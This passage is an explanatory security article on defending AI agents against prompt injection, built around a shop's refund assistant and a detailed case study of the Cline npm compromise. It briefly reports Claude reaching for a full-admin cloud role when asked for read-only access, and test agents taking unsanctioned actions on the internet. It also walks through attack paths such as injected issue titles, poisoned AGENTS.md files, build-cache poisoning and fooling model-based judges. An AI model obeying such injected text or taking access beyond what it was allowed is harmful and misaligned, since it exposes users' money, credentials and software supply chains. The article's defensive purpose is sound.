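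Xiang and colleagues would go further and let retrieved text lead to new plans, with a language model judging whether each change is legitimate. To make the judge harder to fool, they would show it only a short structured description of the change, not the raw text. They point out that some earlier systems remained open to attack because they gave the judging model unrestricted text. Their proposal is a position paper without test results, and a structured description can still contain a false claim.

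The objection matters more for some jobs than for others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice and order of actions should depend on untrusted text. That is mostly true of the shop, where nearly every email leads to a refund, a standard answer or a handoff to the employee.

The printer guide does have to direct the assistant. The employee can read it first and endorse it, or she can run the setup in a separate session that has access only to the printer. In that session, a malicious guide could misconfigure the printer, but it couldn't reach the order database or the refund tool.

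## Checking the model's actions before they take effect

However little an email can influence, the assistant still proposes actions, and some of them will be wrong. An email can supply the number of somebody else's order, and a model can misread a price without any attacker's help. The shop can still prevent the loss after the model has produced a tool call and before the software carries it out. Ordinary validation works again at this point, because a tool call has a defined structure:

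```
pay_refund(order_number="40718256", amount=24.00)
```

The call names one of a few tools and supplies the arguments, or details, that the tool needs. The shop can define an acceptable refund in a few lines of code, although nobody can write formal rules for what counts as an honest complaint. The code returns the same result whether the call came from an injected instruction, a customer's lie or the model's own mistake.

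Checking actions in code works less well for tools that take free text. Before the assistant sends a reply, code can check who will receive it, but it can't determine whether the shop intended the reply to promise free delivery.

### The reference monitor

The classic form of such a check is the reference monitor, a component that receives every request for access and allows or refuses it according to a policy. The idea goes back to Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

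- It checks every request, which is the principle of complete mediation.
- The programs it controls can't alter it or its policy.
- It is small enough for people to examine and test thoroughly.

A language model can't meet the third requirement, but a short piece of code can.

The first requirement determines where the check belongs. If a developer puts the refund rules in the loop around the model, just after the model produces its output, a call that reaches the refund tool by another route will escape them. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) reports on products that accepted data formatted as a tool call without checking that the model had produced it. In several cases the model never ran, so its instructions and filters never applied. The flaws were not equally easy to reach; for instance, one required a login, and others required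 code already running inside the agent's sandbox.

The shop should therefore put the rules in the refund tool. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a protected subsystem. Only the subsystem's own programs can reach the protected data, and other programs have to call them at specified entry points. In the shop, only the refund tool has the credential for the payment company. It runs as a separate service, so a fault in the assistant's code can't change its rules.

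The check also has to receive requests in terms that the policy can use. If an agent works by clicking on a payment website, a rule about refunds is hard to apply to a click at a certain point on the screen. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which checks the web requests that a browser agent's clicks produce, because those requests show what the agent is trying to do.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, covers cases nobody thought of. The tool refuses every call unless a rule permits it. If the order database is down, the tool can't confirm who placed the order, so it pays nothing. A mistake in such rules usually blocks an honest customer, who complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions may go unnoticed for months.

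### Treating the model's output as untrusted input

If a tool mishandles its arguments, it can do damage before it reaches any rule about refunds. On 7 May, Microsoft (2026) described two such flaws, since fixed, in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents.

The first flaw was in a search tool. In Microsoft's demonstration, an assistant looked for hotels and the model supplied the name of a city. The framework pasted that name into a line of code and ran it. An attacker who could influence the model could make it supply code instead of a city, and Microsoft's researchers used this to start a program on the computer running the agent. The framework checked the line for dangerous names, but its list was incomplete. The repaired version accepts only certain harmless operations, such as comparisons and arithmetic.

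This is close to SQL injection, except that a model sits between the attacker and the vulnerable code. The model worked as designed, and a better model would not have fixed the flaw. Microsoft concludes that developers must treat any argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

The shop's software has to handle the model's output according to where it goes next.

| Destination | What the software does |
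|---|---|
| Order database | Sends the output as a value in a parameterised query |
| Employee's screen | Displays plain text, and loads no images from addresses in it |
| Folder of saved attachments | Chooses the file name itself and checks that the final location is inside the folder |
| Another model, or stored memory | Treats the output as text by the least trusted writer in the context that produced it |
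| Command line | Never sends it there |

### Rules for the refund tool

The shop gives its refund tool four rules.

1. The order belongs to the sender of the email.
2. The amount does not exceed the price paid, counting earlier refunds on the same order.
3. The money returns to the original card.
4. The assistant can refund each customer at most $100 a day.

In slightly simplified code:

```
def pay_refund(order_number, amount, sender):
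    order = find_order(order_number)
    if order is None or order.customer != sender:
        return refuse()
    if amount <= 0 or order.refunded + amount > order.price_paid:
        return refuse()
    if refunded_today(sender) + amount > 100:
        return pass_to_employee()
    return refund_to_card(order.original_card, amount)
```

The model supplies only the order number and the amount. The software takes the sender from the authenticated email and the card from the order record, so an email can't direct the refund to a different card. The test for amounts of zero or less prevents a refund of minus $500 from lowering the day's total and making room for larger refunds.

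Xiang and colleagues describe a policy as a test applied to the proposed step and the history before it. The fourth rule needs that history because five refunds of $30 look harmless individually. The tool has to keep its own record, since the assistant starts a fresh context for each email. It also has to process each customer's refunds one at a time, because two simultaneous calls could otherwise both read the day's total before either has added to it.

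The first rule needs stating, even if it may look obvious. In June 2026 Willison reported that strangers had taken over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to link new email addresses to the accounts. He doubts that this counts as prompt injection, since the strangers simply asked. Code that required confirmation from the address already on the account would have blocked the change.

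Now suppose that 20 customers collude and the assistant does everything their emails ask. The most they can get is

20 × $100 = $2,000 a day.

The shop can calculate this without knowing how often injections succeed, because the figure assumes that all of them do. Customers gain nothing by sending a thousand emails instead of twenty. If the tool had no limits, the model could send any amount to any card, and a single customer could take everything the payment account can pay out with one email and one call. With $60,000 in the account, the loss would be thirty times as large.

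The second rule also limits the total over time. If each of the 20 customers has bought goods for $300, together they can recover $6,000 over three days before the tool blocks further refunds. The shop has lost the goods, but it hasn't paid out more than it took in. More accounts would increase the daily loss, though each one needs a paid order.

The limits inconvenience some honest customers. Anyone returning a $140 coffee machine has to wait for the employee, as does anyone whose original card has expired. The shop also has to update the rules, for instance when it starts selling gifts that the recipient may return.

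The rules fail when the facts they rely on are wrong. They allow a refund for a kettle that isn't broken or an order whose recorded price is too high. They also can't detect when someone has taken over a customer's email account, although the third rule still sends the money to the customer's own card.

### Short-lived and narrow credentials

A program uses a credential, such as the secret key a payment company issues to a shop, to prove to another service what it is allowed to do. Anyone who obtained a key for the whole account could change where the shop's income goes, while a narrower key could allow only refunds. A short-lived credential expires, perhaps after ten minutes, so a thief who finds it in a log the next day can't use it.

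The shop can further limit access to its order database. When the assistant starts on Ana's email, the software obtains a credential that gives access only to Ana's orders and expires when the reply is ready. If a bug makes the order search request Ben's order, the database rejects the request. The software should also keep credentials out of the context, because a model can't reveal one it has never received. Google promises similar protection for its Gemini Spark agent, according to an announcement that Willison quotes.

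The right permissions depend on the task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to comment on one entry in a project's issue tracker. It needs to open that entry and write in its comment box, but needs no other access to the project. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent no longer needs write access. Issuing a new credential for each task requires a service that somebody has to build and run, and many outside services offer only a few broad permissions. Credentials may also expire before a long job finishes.

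Employees and agents may also ask for broader credentials than they need, since broader credentials are less likely to cause an error. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but an automated check stopped it.

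An attacker who steers the agent can use the agent's credential while it is valid, without stealing it. The application therefore still needs to enforce its refund rules, even if the refund credential lasts only ten minutes.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can run without access to the rest of the computer. Coding agents need one because they run code they have just written or downloaded. The shop's assistant has no tool for running code, but the shop could still sandbox the program that converts customers' photographs. A flaw in that program would then expose one photograph and not the order database.

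UT Austin's slides show how different controls affect an attack in which a comment in a proposed code change contains an instruction for the reviewing agent to upload the user's login key. A file sandbox prevents the agent from reading the key, which is stored outside the project. A checkpoint, a saved copy of the project's earlier state, does not prevent the disclosure.

Sandboxes take work to set up, and some tasks need a file or program outside them. Sandboxes tend to fail where exceptions are made for these tasks, as happened with Semantic Kernel's second flaw. The agent could run code in an isolated cloud environment, and a helper function on the user's own machine copied files out of it. The isolation itself worked, but the framework's developers had accidentally listed the helper as a tool, so the model could call it and choose where on the machine to save the file. Microsoft removed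 the helper from the model's list of tools and added an optional check on the file's location for developers who call the helper from their own code.

Attackers can also use an agent to reach local services. Many of these programs accept any request from the same computer, assuming that only the owner's software can send one. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and can contact these programs breaks that assumption. In June, Microsoft (2026) described such a flaw in a development version of AutoGen Studio, a tool for building agents. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before it reached the standard Python package registry, and advises authenticating and isolating local services as well.

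### Limits on outgoing traffic

The software can also restrict which outside addresses the assistant contacts. The shop would allow only the payment company, the mail server and the model's supplier. An injected instruction could still cause the assistant to try to send the customer list to any other server, but the connection would fail.

In June 2026, OpenAI released a version of this for ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests that could carry private data. Willison welcomed it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI warns that injected text can still reach the model, for instance through a saved copy of a web page, and make its answers wrong. Its security chief said the mode was not meant for everyone, because users lose some functions.

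Limits on outgoing traffic also protect people outside the company. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave agents open internet access while testing their hacking skills. Across 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned actions on the internet, some aimed at real people and organisations.

A list of approved addresses fails when an approved service can pass data on, as in EchoLeak. Willison describes a similar flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Its list included Anthropic's own service but didn't restrict which account there could receive a file, so an attacker could have one sent to their own account. In another case, Claude's tool for reading web pages was allowed to follow links it found on a page, and an attacker could learn private facts from which links the model chose. Anthropic has since removed that permission.

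For the shop, the approved mail server is the largest opening because the assistant's job includes sending replies. The reply tool therefore needs its own rule that allows replies only to the sender of the email.

### Human approval

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives somebody a chance to judge whether the access is needed. The employee's approval serves that purpose. She can catch problems that no rule mentions, such as when a customer whose kettle gave off sparks needs a safety warning more than a refund.

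Human approval is the most burdensome of these controls because it takes a person's attention. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes approval as the bottleneck once coding sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

People also stop reading the requests. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, which suggests that they give more thought to a plan than to each new command. The 97% figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands.

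Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Each worked on a coding task, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

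Anthropic sells the automated check that it compared with these testers. The testers also weren't risking their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own money. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain without fatigue, and an employee who approves refunds all afternoon is in a similar position. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their test of Prudentia that users reject injected actions, and these results suggest that was optimistic.

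The automated check, a language model that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. But automated approvers and command checkers have had security flaws themselves, and Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

The shop should save the employee's attention for a few decisions. UT Austin's slides advise choosing in advance which actions must never become routine, such as sending data out or publishing software, and letting reversible work proceed without prompts. Under the rules above, the employee sees only refunds over the daily limit and cases that the assistant can't resolve. The screen should show her the order record and the customer's own words, since a misled model would write a misleading summary. The shop could also occasionally include an obviously wrong refund, with the payment disabled, to test whether she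 still notices.

### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose the shop puts three layers in front of an action, and each misses 10% of attacks when tested separately. It is tempting to multiply:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

This is correct only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attack which passes the first layer is no more likely than any other to pass the second. The general formula is

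P(all three miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed).

If the second and third layers each miss 80% of what reaches them, the result is

0.10 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

| 1,000 attacks | Pass the first layer | Pass the second | Pass the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Second and third miss 80% of what reaches them | 100 | 80 | 64 |

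Testing each layer separately doesn't show the difference. The second layer can miss only 10% of all attacks and still miss 80% of those that got past the first, if it catches nearly everything the first one catches. The shop has to test each layer on the attacks that got past the layers before it.

For example, the automated check in Anthropic's experiment missed 116 of the 1,053 commands. The testers refused 6 of those 116, but would have refused about 16 if their failures had been independent of the check's. Using both would have reduced the missed commands only from 116 to 110, which is little benefit for interrupting somebody at every step.

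Layers made of language models are especially likely to fail together when they all read the same text. If the assistant mistakes a malicious email for an ordinary complaint, the model that checks the assistant may do the same, because suppliers train their models on similar material with similar methods. An attacker can also address several models in one email, including a model that judges another's actions. Xiang and colleagues give the example of AgentArmor, a defence that tracks where data goes but relies on a model that reads the raw text to do this tracking.

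Using a model from another company is not enough to make failures independent. In a test for Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tuned attacks against Claude Opus 4.7. Without an approval check, the same attacks succeeded in 19% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although nobody had tuned them for it, and in only 0.09% against newer Claude models. The 19% may partly reflect weaknesses that GPT-5.6 Sol would have shown against any attacks.

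The refund rules fail for different reasons than the models do. The email isn't an input to the rules, so its wording can't change what they allow, and an attack that has passed three models still can't get more than $100 a day for one customer. A programming mistake in the rules could let an attack through, but the mistake would have to exist already, and the email would have to lead the model to make the exact call that exploits it.

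Rules in code can share a weakness too. The first refund rule, the credential for one customer's orders and the restriction on replies all depend on knowing who sent the email. If somebody takes over Ana's email account, none of the three stops the intruder from posing as Ana, and the assistant may tell the intruder her home address. The shop can make the credential independent of the email account by requiring customers to log in to its website before the assistant opens their orders, with a password that can't be reset by email alone.

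## One compromised release followed through every control

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run in their code editor or from the command line. On 17 February 2026, an unauthorized person published version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool on npm. For about eight hours, anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a different agent they hadn't asked for. Rizwan (2026) gave the company's account in *Post-mortem* a week later. The attack probably began with a stranger's text in a model's context and ended with a package on npm under Cline's name, so it tests nearly all the controls the shop would use.

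### From an issue tracker to a release

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a GitHub Actions workflow in which Claude sorted new entries in the project's issue tracker and could run shell commands on the build machine. By default, only people who can already change the project can trigger the component that the workflow used, but Cline opened it to any GitHub user. Anthropic's *Security* (2025), the component's documentation, called lifting this restriction "a significant security risk" and advised doing so only in workflows with extremely limited permissions.

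Cline's workflow had permission to read the project's code and edit issues, and, as Willison (2026) notes, it had no access to the publishing credentials. But those permissions covered only requests to GitHub, and the workflow shared a build cache with the nightly release workflow, which did have the credentials.

Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered that an issue's title could lead Claude to run an outsider's code, which could then poison the cache and reach the credentials. He reported this on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. According to Khan's *Clinejection* (2026), he followed up three times and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes.

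Cline then replaced its publishing credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked an npm page that showed no active tokens for the organisation, although the exposed token still worked. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working Cline credentials. He forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token.

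At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 am and soon afterwards deprecated 2.3.0, which warns people who install it but doesn't remove it. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads.

### What Cline confirms and what others infer

Cline confirms the workflow's settings, the unanswered report, the failed revocation and the contents of the package, but doesn't say how the intruder got the token. Its post-mortem describes the path through the issue title and the cache only as one an attacker could have taken. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* likewise states only that an unknown actor "reportedly" took this path.

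*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the rest from public records of GitHub activity. On 28 January, an unknown account copied the Cline project and, twelve minutes later, opened an issue with a title containing injected instructions. Within minutes, it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly releases failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised because a cache-poisoning tool he had published can cause it. Together, these records make the path through the cache likely, but none shows the theft.

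The intruder used the account twelve days before Khan published his findings, so the idea can't have come from his article. Bargury thinks the intruder copied tests Khan had run in a public duplicate of the project. Because OpenClaw is legitimate software, he also believes the intruder was a bug hunter making a point. That is plausible, but a criminal testing a stolen token might also start with something harmless.

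The sources disagree about how serious the release was. OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates it as low severity, while Bargury writes that the severity is as high as it gets. The low rating fits what the package did. Likhith warns that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service with broad access to the machine, but Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that this release neither installed nor started that service. Bargury's rating makes sense given the token, whose holder could have published any code under Cline's name. A company that handles alerts in order of severity would have left this one until last if it relied on OSV's rating.

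### What each control would have seen

| Control | What it would have seen | Would it have stopped the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary map | A path from any GitHub user to a shell, and from there through the cache to the release workflow | Yes, if the map included the cache and somebody acted on it |
| Input validation | A short issue title in ordinary English | No |
| File hashes | The same program file as in version 2.2.3; a new hash for the whole package, as with every release | No, but users pinned to an older version were safe |
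| Build provenance | No provenance, and an ordinary npm account as publisher | No, but users could have refused to install it |
| Dependency audit | No known flaw while the release was current | No, but it helps to find affected machines later |
| Model resistance | An instruction that looked like part of the job | No |
| Tool permissions | A sorting agent with a shell and file-writing tools | Yes, by removing those tools |
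| Credential separation | A nightly workflow whose credentials could also publish normal releases | Yes, if the nightly token had worked only for a separate nightly package |

The hash result is the easiest to misread. Cline compared the package with version 2.2.3 and found the program file byte-for-byte identical. Only the metadata file, package.json, had changed, with a new version number and an instruction to install OpenClaw after Cline. A reviewer who compared only the program file would have approved the release. Package metadata can cause code to run, so a comparison has to cover every file.

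A dependency audit would have missed OpenClaw because the package installed it with a script and, like the ClawHavoc skills, didn't declare it as a component. The reviewed entry in the vulnerability database dates from 19 February, two days after the clean release.

The missing provenance was the clearest warning sign. Plate found that Cline's own pipeline had published a nightly version with provenance on the same day. The timestamp in that version's name puts it 51 minutes after the unauthorised release. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged 2.3.0 fourteen minutes after publication because the publisher had changed, the provenance was missing and an install script had appeared. StepSecurity sells this kind of monitoring, but anyone can check all three signals in npm's public records.

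Likhith also writes that all earlier legitimate releases had come from the automated pipeline with provenance. This seems to conflict with Cline's account, which presents provenance as new from version 2.4.0. If some earlier releases lacked it, there would have been less reason for a user's tool to reject 2.3.0. Plate adds that developers can check provenance by hand only for the packages they choose themselves, and need their package manager to check the hundreds of dependencies that come with them.

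The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant one in the Gray Swan competition. Khan writes that it obeyed the injected title in every test he ran on a copy of the project. He doesn't say how many he ran, but this looks like one of the weak scenarios that a low average can hide. Installing a package is a normal step in sorting a bug report, and Claude couldn't see what the package would do once installed.

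### The change that would have broken the chain

Removing the shell and the file-writing tools would have stopped the attack at its first step. An injected title could still have led Claude to mislabel an issue or post a foolish comment, but not to run an outsider's code. Maintainers could have made this change without knowing how the cache works, and sorting issues rarely requires a shell. Khan recommended the change, and Cline now says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell.

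This answer assumes that the token leaked as Khan and Bargury describe. If it leaked some other way, only revoking it would have prevented the release. Cline could have revoked it on 9 February, and again when Khan forwarded the anonymous warning.

Other controls would have helped less than they seem to. Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but that approval was part of the release workflow, and anyone with the token could publish to npm outside it. The separation between nightly and production releases was also weak, because both used the same npm package and a token for that package could publish either.

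### Agents in other build pipelines

Many projects have a similar arrangement. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention the component Cline used. Another 2,200 mention OpenAI's equivalent, and 1,600 mention Google's.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, scanned 13,392 workflows that use AI components. After reviewing the scanner's reports by hand, they judged 496 of the workflows (3.7%) exploitable. In 86.5% of these, the attacker's text could arrive in the title or body of an issue, as it did at Cline. Only 21 of the 1,033 components they examined offered an explicit way to control who could trigger them. Cline used one of the better components but had turned off its restriction on who could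 trigger it.

They advise developers to give the agent only the issue's number and let it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's text out of the developer's instructions, so a model trained to rank its sources should trust that text less. But the model still reads it, and the advice would have done little to protect Cline if Claude had still had shell access.

Isbarov and colleagues ran real workflows in temporary GitHub projects instead of simulating them. Six of the nine models they tested resisted every injection that arrived in an issue or in the description of a proposed code change. But when an outsider's change included an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, the agent's software loaded the file as the project owner's guidance. Seven of the nine models followed the injected instructions in both attacks that used such a file. Each attack ran only five times,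 so a model that resisted all five attempts could still fail as often as 43% of the time.

They also measured how much several restrictions reduce attacks on an agent that reviews proposed changes, and what each costs in useful work.

| Restriction | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the project's access token on disk | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
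| Remove the agent's risky tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Delete Markdown files from the proposed change | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All three together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The last restriction stops every attack in the set because all of them come from outsiders, but it also denies outsiders the service. If the agent's tools are removed instead, five attacks still work. One runs up the owner's bill, and the other four persuade the agent to overlook a fault in the code, which requires no tools. Cline's agent only sorted issues, so attackers could not have used it this way, and restricting its tools would have been more effective there than in this test.

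### Cline's remedies

Cline removed the issue-sorting workflow and stopped using caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. These changes close the path that Khan described, but they also slow release builds. In June, GitHub made a similar change for everyone. *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that runs which outsiders can trigger may no longer write to the cache that a project's main branch uses. This gives other projects with an agent like Cline's some protection even if their maintainers don't know about the problem, though the agent can still leak any secret it can read.

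Cline also now publishes to npm only through its GitHub workflow, with an identity token and build provenance. This would have prevented the release of 17 February, because there would have been no stored token to steal. It wouldn't stop an intruder who takes over the release workflow, as happened at TanStack three months later. The attackers there extracted an identity token, although npm claims in its documentation that these tokens "cannot be extracted or reused". Provenance therefore protects Cline's users mainly because Cline also removed the cache from the release workflow.

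npm suggests adding a step in which a person approves each release. An intruder in the workflow would then have to wait for a release that somebody expects, or persuade the approver.

Cline was still working on its remedy for the unanswered report when it published its post-mortem. It promised a formal process with response times and active monitoring of its reporting channels. This may matter more than any of the technical changes. If Bargury's dates are right, the intruder acted 27 days after Khan's report, so Cline could have removed the workflow in time if it had answered within the first three weeks. Wang and colleagues, who found the 496 exploitable workflows, had trouble delivering their reports because 102 of the 187 projects they tried first had no private channel for them. Cline had a private channel but didn't act on what arrived there.

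### What to log and which events should raise an alert

An investigator needs to know which text the agent read, what it did next and which credentials were within reach. The project should record the following for each run of an agent:

- who triggered it, and the full text as it was at that moment;
- every tool call, with its arguments and result;
- every outside address that the run contacted;
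- every write to a cache or other shared store, and the workflow that made it.

The project should keep its own copy of the text because outsiders can edit or delete what they wrote. The January issue has since disappeared from Cline's tracker, and Bargury recovered its original title from a public archive. The project should also record cache writes, since GitHub's audit log doesn't, according to the blog post *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*. The agent shouldn't be able to change any of these records, and the project should remove credentials from them before anyone else can read them.

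Some events are rare enough to alert a person immediately:

1. A new version appears on the registry without a successful release run to match it. The program that checks this should ask the registry, because an intruder with a token never touches the pipeline.
2. A package's publisher changes, its provenance disappears or it gains an install script.
3. A release job fails in a step that almost never fails. Khan spotted the strange failures in Cline's nightly runs from outside, two weeks before the unauthorised release.
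4. An agent that should only read and label tries to install software or write to a cache. Even a refused attempt is worth investigating.
5. Somebody uses a credential from a new address or for a new purpose. Microsoft (2026) recommends a separate key for each workflow, which makes this easier to notice and shows which workflow leaked.

The first alert would have reported version 2.3.0 within minutes, as it would have done for TanStack's malicious packages.

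### How to confirm that a credential is dead

Before revoking anything, the project should stop the workflow that leaked, or the replacement credentials may leak as well. It then lists every credential that the workflow could have reached, including those in any job that reads from the same cache. For each one, the steps are:

1. Identify the credential by its ID or a hash of its value. Names are unreliable when several tokens have similar ones.
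2. Use it for a harmless request, such as reading account details, and confirm that the request works. If this step is skipped, a later refusal proves nothing, because the request might never have worked.
3. Revoke it. npm warns that this can take up to an hour.
4. Repeat the same request with the old credential. The service should refuse it.
5. Look through the service's records for anything done with it since the leak.

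The test needs the old value, so the project mustn't overwrite its only copy before step 4. Cline's staff relied on a list of active tokens, which didn't include the exposed one. Cline now tests the credential itself.

After a project moves to identity tokens, npm still accepts stored tokens until the owner selects a setting that disallows them. Plate infers from the registry's records that Cline had left this setting off. If the setting had been on, the forgotten token would have been useless, even though Cline had deleted the wrong one.

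### How to check past releases against their source

After an intrusion, a project also has to find out whether any earlier release was malicious. Cline examined everything it had published between 21 December and 17 February on npm and three marketplaces for editor extensions. It matched each extension version to a tagged commit in the source code and a run of the release workflow. For npm, it downloaded every package from the original exposure period and compared the files with the source.

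The npm check was the stronger one. If an intruder takes over a release run, the malicious version will still match a commit and a run. Cline doesn't say it compared the contents of its extensions, and Khan's evidence suggests somebody had poisoned the cache used by the nightly extension builds. A thorough check would rebuild each version from source on a clean machine, without the cache, and compare every file. If the build isn't reproducible, a reviewer would have to explain each difference.

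On 11 February, Cline told Khan that it had found no unauthorised releases and that users needed to take no action. Its finding may well have been true, but a check of past releases could not rule out a later one. The unauthorised release came six days later because the token still worked.

The shop could follow the same order if it suspected that an email had misled its assistant. It would stop the assistant, save the email and the tool calls, replace the payment key, and test that the old key no longer works. It would then check every refund since that email against the order records and the payment company's own list. The assistant's log isn't enough, because someone who had copied the key could have issued refunds without the assistant.
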